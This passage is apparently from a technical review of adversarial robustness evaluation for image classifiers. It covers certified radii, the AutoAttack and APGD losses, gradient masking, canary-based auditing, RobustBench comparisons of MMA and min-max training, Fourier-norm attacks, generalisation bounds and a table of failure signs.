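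A small enough L is hard to find. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes numerical bounds on L for standard networks as vacuous, meaning the resulting certificates are too small to be useful. Some networks have a small L by design, but this lowers their clean accuracy. Randomised smoothing, which MACER uses, works with any network but needs hundreds to thousands of forward passes per prediction. It also certifies the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

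Faghri and colleagues estimate the training radius directly by attacking all the training examples at a range of perturbation sizes and taking the largest size that causes no errors. This can overestimate the training radius, because the attack may miss errors. Since only the smallest radius matters, it makes sense to run a quick attack on every training image and then a much longer one on the few hundred images with the smallest estimates.

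### A radius for each image or accuracy at one budget

Most papers report robust accuracy at a single budget, which Liang and colleagues consider a poor measure of robustness. A network that is more accurate than another at one budget may be less accurate at a different budget, as with Ding and colleagues' min-max networks.

Liang and colleagues also argue that robust accuracy depends too much on the choice of attack. When the budget exceeds an image's radius, infinitely many perturbations may fool the network. Some change a few pixels a lot and others change many pixels slightly, and different attacks tend to find different kinds. The radius is a single number even if several perturbations of that size fool the network. Comparing radii also shows which images are most fragile.

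The choice of attack mattered little in their own test of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, accuracy was 69.4% under APGD with cross-entropy and 67.3% under APGD and PWCF combined, each with two losses. A minimum-norm search can also fail, as FAB did in the ℓ1 norm. The better reason to measure radii is that they give the robust accuracy at every budget instead of at only one.

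Radii can also show that a budget is unreasonable. Liang and colleagues tested a network using a perceptual distance, which compares images by the features another network computes from them. Earlier work had set the budget at 0.5, but all 85 radii they measured were far smaller. Within that budget, PWCF with a margin loss fooled the network on every validation image. Fast-LPA with cross-entropy, an earlier attack, found valid perturbations for only 3.5% of the images, so someone who used only that attack would have thought the network very robust.

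### Longer attacks and planted examples

Evaluating "across budgets" can also mean varying the number of attack steps while ε stays fixed. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a linear classifier to each of 42 pretrained image networks and measured the share of correctly classified images that stayed correctly classified under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.25. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, this share fell from 60.1% with 10 steps to 8.4% with 200. For another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, it fell by only 2 percentage points.

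The 10-step survival rates gave no indication of which networks would lose the most. Their rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006. A better predictor was how much further the 10-step attack lowered the score margin than a one-step attack did:

$$\text{drift}=\frac{\text{drop after 10 steps}-\text{drop after one step}}{\text{drop predicted from the slope at the image}}$$

If the slope predicts a drop of 2, and the attack achieves a drop of 1.5 in one step and 3.5 in ten, the drift is 1. A large drift means the attack gained a lot by changing direction, so it may gain even more with additional steps. The median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss.

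This could save a lot of computation, since the 200-step attacks took 41 GPU-hours and the 10-step attacks took 2. Seventeen of the networks lost at least 20 points under the longer attack. The 11 networks with the highest drift were all among them, compared with only 5 of the 11 chosen by survival rate. But these networks had ordinary pretraining, and the gap between PGD and AutoAttack is usually small after min-max training. Drift is probably most useful for methods that enlarge the radius in less tested ways.

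Ordinary test sets may also contain few of the most fragile cases. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, plant such cases in the training data:

1. Use a reference network to find training images that seem to lie close to a decision boundary.
2. Replace their labels with the most likely wrong class and train the network to be tested.
3. Keep the planted images on which the network has learned the wrong label.
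4. Look for the smallest perturbation that brings back the original label.

One experiment used min-max training on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the labels changed. At 8/255, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.8% of correctly classified images, while the search restored the original label on 91.1% of the images with changed labels. The changed labels contradict the rest of the data, and those images were near a boundary to begin with, so the difference does not mean that ordinary images are more fragile than they seem. The experiment does show that average accuracy is a poor guide to the most fragile training points, which determine the training radius.

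### Why attacks can miss errors

A large measured radius is false if the attack failed for reasons unrelated to robustness. One cause, described by Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, is the scale of the scores. With z for the scores and p for the predicted probabilities, the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

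Suppose the true class's score is at least 1.1 higher than every other class's score. Multiplying all scores by 100 raises this gap to at least 110 without changing any prediction or radius. The probabilities of the wrong classes are then too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work much better. They therefore propose a loss in which the scale cancels:

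$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores.

The step size can also make PGD fail. With a fixed step, the loss often stops rising after a few iterations, so more iterations don't help. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

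AutoAttack combines APGD on each of the two losses with FAB and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published classifiers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers, the difference was more than 10 points.

Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds to a trained network an operator that removes small variations of the features around their mean. This raised the robust accuracy of a leading CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%. RobustBench reports that accuracy fell to 68.94%, about two points below the original network's AutoAttack score, under an attack adapted to the operator, which used a smooth substitute for it when computing gradients. The highest AutoAttack score on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 75.28%, is also an overestimate.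 It belongs to another network with this operator, which ranks second because its accuracy falls to 73.10% under the adapted attack.

Croce and colleagues limit RobustBench to defences that standard attacks can test fairly. Networks must have gradients that are generally non-zero, always give the same output for the same input, and make predictions without solving an optimisation problem. MMA and DyART produce ordinary networks that satisfy these rules. Croce and colleagues also accept results from stronger attacks designed for a particular defence, and rank each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for it.

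### MMA and min-max training on RobustBench

Ding and colleagues reported 47.18% robust accuracy at 8/255 for their main MMA network. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 41.44%, so about one in eight of the images they counted as robust were not robust. Their 320 PGD attacks per image missed errors that AutoAttack's four more varied attacks found.

The same change of test barely affected TRADES. Ding and colleagues measured 52.9% for the published network, and RobustBench lists 53.08% at an almost identical budget. The gap between MMA and TRADES therefore grew from about 6 points to nearly 12. This suggests that PGD misses some of MMA's errors, which fits Ding and colleagues' finding that MMA's loss could become very flat around the images.

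As of April 2026, MMA is 84th of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard. The best model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Most of this 32-point lead comes from larger networks and more training data. MMA used a WideResNet-28-4, which has 28 layers and four times the standard width. The best model has 94 layers, 16 times the standard width and roughly 60 times as many weights, and its training used 300 million synthetic images. A path through other leaderboard entries gives a rough breakdown:

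| Training method, network and added images | Robust accuracy (%) | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| MMA, WideResNet-28-4, none | 41.44 | |
| Adversarial training with newer data augmentation, ResNet-18, none | 52.48 | 11.0 |
| Same method, WideResNet-34-10, none | 57.81 | 5.3 |
| Decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss, WideResNet-28-10, 20 million synthetic | 67.73 | 9.9 |
| Best model, WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic | 73.71 | 6.0 |

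The last three steps, which mainly reflect model size and data, account for 21 of the 32 points. The third step also changes the training method, but the decoupled loss reached only 57.09% on a WideResNet-34-10 without synthetic images, so nearly all of that gain comes from the data.

The first 11 points are harder to attribute to size or data. A ResNet-18 has only about twice as many weights as MMA's network, and neither was trained on extra images. Part of the gain comes from newer training techniques, which might help MMA too. But in Xu and colleagues' controlled comparison on one type of network, MMA scored 9 points lower than min-max training, so much of the difference probably comes from MMA itself.

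The original min-max network from Mądry and colleagues scores only 44.04%, though it has about eight times as many weights as the MMA network. MMA was therefore not far behind the min-max training of its time, but min-max training has since improved a lot.

DyART ranks much higher, in 18th place, with 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy. It used a WideResNet-28-10 and 10 million synthetic images. Fixed-budget methods on the same network reach 61.04% robust accuracy with 1 million synthetic images and 67.31% with 20 million. DyART's robust accuracy falls between these, as its amount of data would suggest, and its clean accuracy is higher than both methods'. The leaderboard's "extra data" column is not useful for such comparisons because it does not count synthetic images.

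### Testing with Fourier-bounded perturbations

All the RobustBench results above use the ℓ∞ norm. To test a different kind of perturbation, Faghri and colleagues attacked leading RobustBench models with perturbations bounded in the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm, which limits the magnitude of every Fourier coefficient. Each step of their attack converts the gradient into frequencies, gives every coefficient magnitude ε without changing its phase, and converts the result back into pixels.

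One study measured the largest ε at which a model's accuracy stays within 1% of its clean accuracy. By this measure, models trained to handle corruptions such as blur, without adversarial training, did about as well as models trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks. At ε = 20/255, all the models had almost zero accuracy. This measure allows some errors on test images, so it is not a training radius.

The failure at 20/255 is less surprising given the size of the attack. For an image with 3,072 numbers, a Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can have an ℓ2 length of √3072 × ε, which is 4.3 at 20/255. This is almost nine times RobustBench's ℓ2 budget and more than twice the longest perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. An ℓ∞ attack of 20/255 can be just as long, and networks trained at 8/255 also keep little accuracy under it.

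Adversarial training in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm gave little extra protection against small Fourier perturbations. Frequency also matters. In one example, an attack using only low frequencies took a perturbation of 50/255 to fool an ordinary network, compared with 8/255 for the other attacks. A classifier should therefore be tested in the norm that matches the expected threat, even if it was trained in another.

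### Does a large training radius help on new data?

A large training radius protects the training images, but new images may lie far from all of them. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, the adversarially trained network was far less robust on test images than on training images. For linear models, Tsilivis and colleagues give bounds on how many errors to expect on new data.

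They assume that a linear rule with weights w* labels every input correctly, even under ℓ∞ attacks of size ε. The bounds also need w* to have a worst-case score margin of at least 1, which the printed statement leaves out. Training on n examples with d features then produces a classifier that maximises the smallest worst-case margin relative to the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of its weights. The bounds on the share of attacked test examples it gets wrong are

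$$\ell_1:\quad \frac{\|w^*\|_1}{2\sqrt n}\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\sqrt{2\log(2d)}+\varepsilon\Big)$$

$$\ell_2:\quad \frac{\|w^*\|_2}{2\sqrt n}\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_2+\varepsilon\sqrt d\Big)$$

plus a term that is the same for both and also shrinks as n grows. Min-max training leads to the ℓ1 solution with coordinate descent and to the ℓ2 solution with gradient descent. The ℓ1 solution has the largest ℓ∞ training radius.

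Which bound is smaller depends on how many entries of w* and of the inputs are non-zero. The table shows the bounds for 512 features, without the shared term and the factor 1/(2√n). "Sparse" means 4 non-zero entries, "dense" means 512, and each non-zero entry has size 1. The bounds are comparable only within a row, because w* needs a different scale in each row.

| True weights | Inputs | ℓ1, ε = 0 | ℓ2, ε = 0 | ℓ1, ε = 0.5 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 |
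|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 1,906 | 512 | 2,162 | 768 |
| Sparse | Dense | 14.9 | 45.3 | 16.9 | 67.9 |
| Dense | Sparse | 1,906 | 45.3 | impossible | impossible |
| Sparse | Sparse | 14.9 | 4 | 16.9 | 26.6 |

With sparse weights and sparse inputs, the ℓ2 bound is smaller without attacks, but the ℓ1 bound is smaller at ε = 0.5. The attack changes which solution is preferred because it can alter all 512 features, including those that are normally zero. With dense weights and sparse inputs, the ℓ2 solution has the smaller bound at every possible ε, so the classifier with the largest ℓ∞ training radius need not be the best on new data. The dense-weight rule cannot withstand an attack of 0.5, since an attack of 4/512, or about 0.008, is enough to cancel its score.

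These are only upper bounds, and a method with a larger bound can still make fewer errors. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore trained linear models on synthetic data with ℓ∞ budgets below ε*, so that at least one linear classifier could classify every attacked training point correctly. They measured the generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on new data.

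With dense weights and inputs, coordinate descent and gradient descent had similar gaps without attacks. In min-max training with few examples, gradient descent's gap was more than 20 points larger than coordinate descent's, a bigger difference than expected from the bounds. With 4 non-zero true weights and dense inputs, coordinate descent was already better without attacks, and its lead grew when training included attacks. It had no advantage when the weights were dense and the inputs very sparse, which is consistent with the bounds.

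The choice of optimiser mattered less at budgets close to ε*, where both methods approach the same solution. For linear models, a larger ℓ∞ training radius often comes with better robustness on new data, especially when there are few training examples, but the benefit depends on the structure of the data.

The evidence for neural networks is mixed. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 7s, using gradient descent and sign gradient descent. Without attacks, the two optimisers did about equally well on test images. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but robust accuracy on the test set was 4.11 percentage points higher with sign gradient descent, averaged over three random seeds. Robust test accuracy also fell late in training with gradient descent, but not with sign gradient descent.

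With convolutional networks on all ten digits, gradient descent instead did better than sign gradient descent. Its lead grew with larger budgets and fewer training examples. Neither outcome follows from the results for linear models, since sign gradient descent maximises the ℓ1 radius there and gradient descent maximises the ℓ2 radius. For networks, the optimiser is therefore another setting to choose by robust accuracy on held-out images.

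### Failure signs

| Sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The measured training radius is more than half the distance between the closest differently labelled training images. | This is impossible, so the attack missed errors. |
| A certificate is larger than the radius an attack found. | There is a bug in one of them, or they use different norms or classifiers. |
| An image's measured ℓ2 radius is larger than its ℓ1 radius. | The ℓ2 search failed, because the ℓ1 perturbation is at least as small in ℓ2. |
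| Dividing all scores by a constant lowers accuracy under attack. | The gradient of cross-entropy had vanished. Use a loss that ignores the scale. |
| Square Attack, or a perturbation made for another network, works where PGD fails. | Gradient masking. |
| Accuracy keeps falling as the attack takes more steps. | The attack is still too short, and the measured radii are too large. |
| Accuracy stays above chance at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. | The attack is broken, because this budget can turn every image into the same grey. |
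| The average radius is large, but some training images have a radius near zero. | Wrong labels or near-duplicates, or a training budget or threshold that is too high for those images. |
| Radii are large on training images and small on test images. | Too little data, or an unsuitable optimiser or family of classifiers. |
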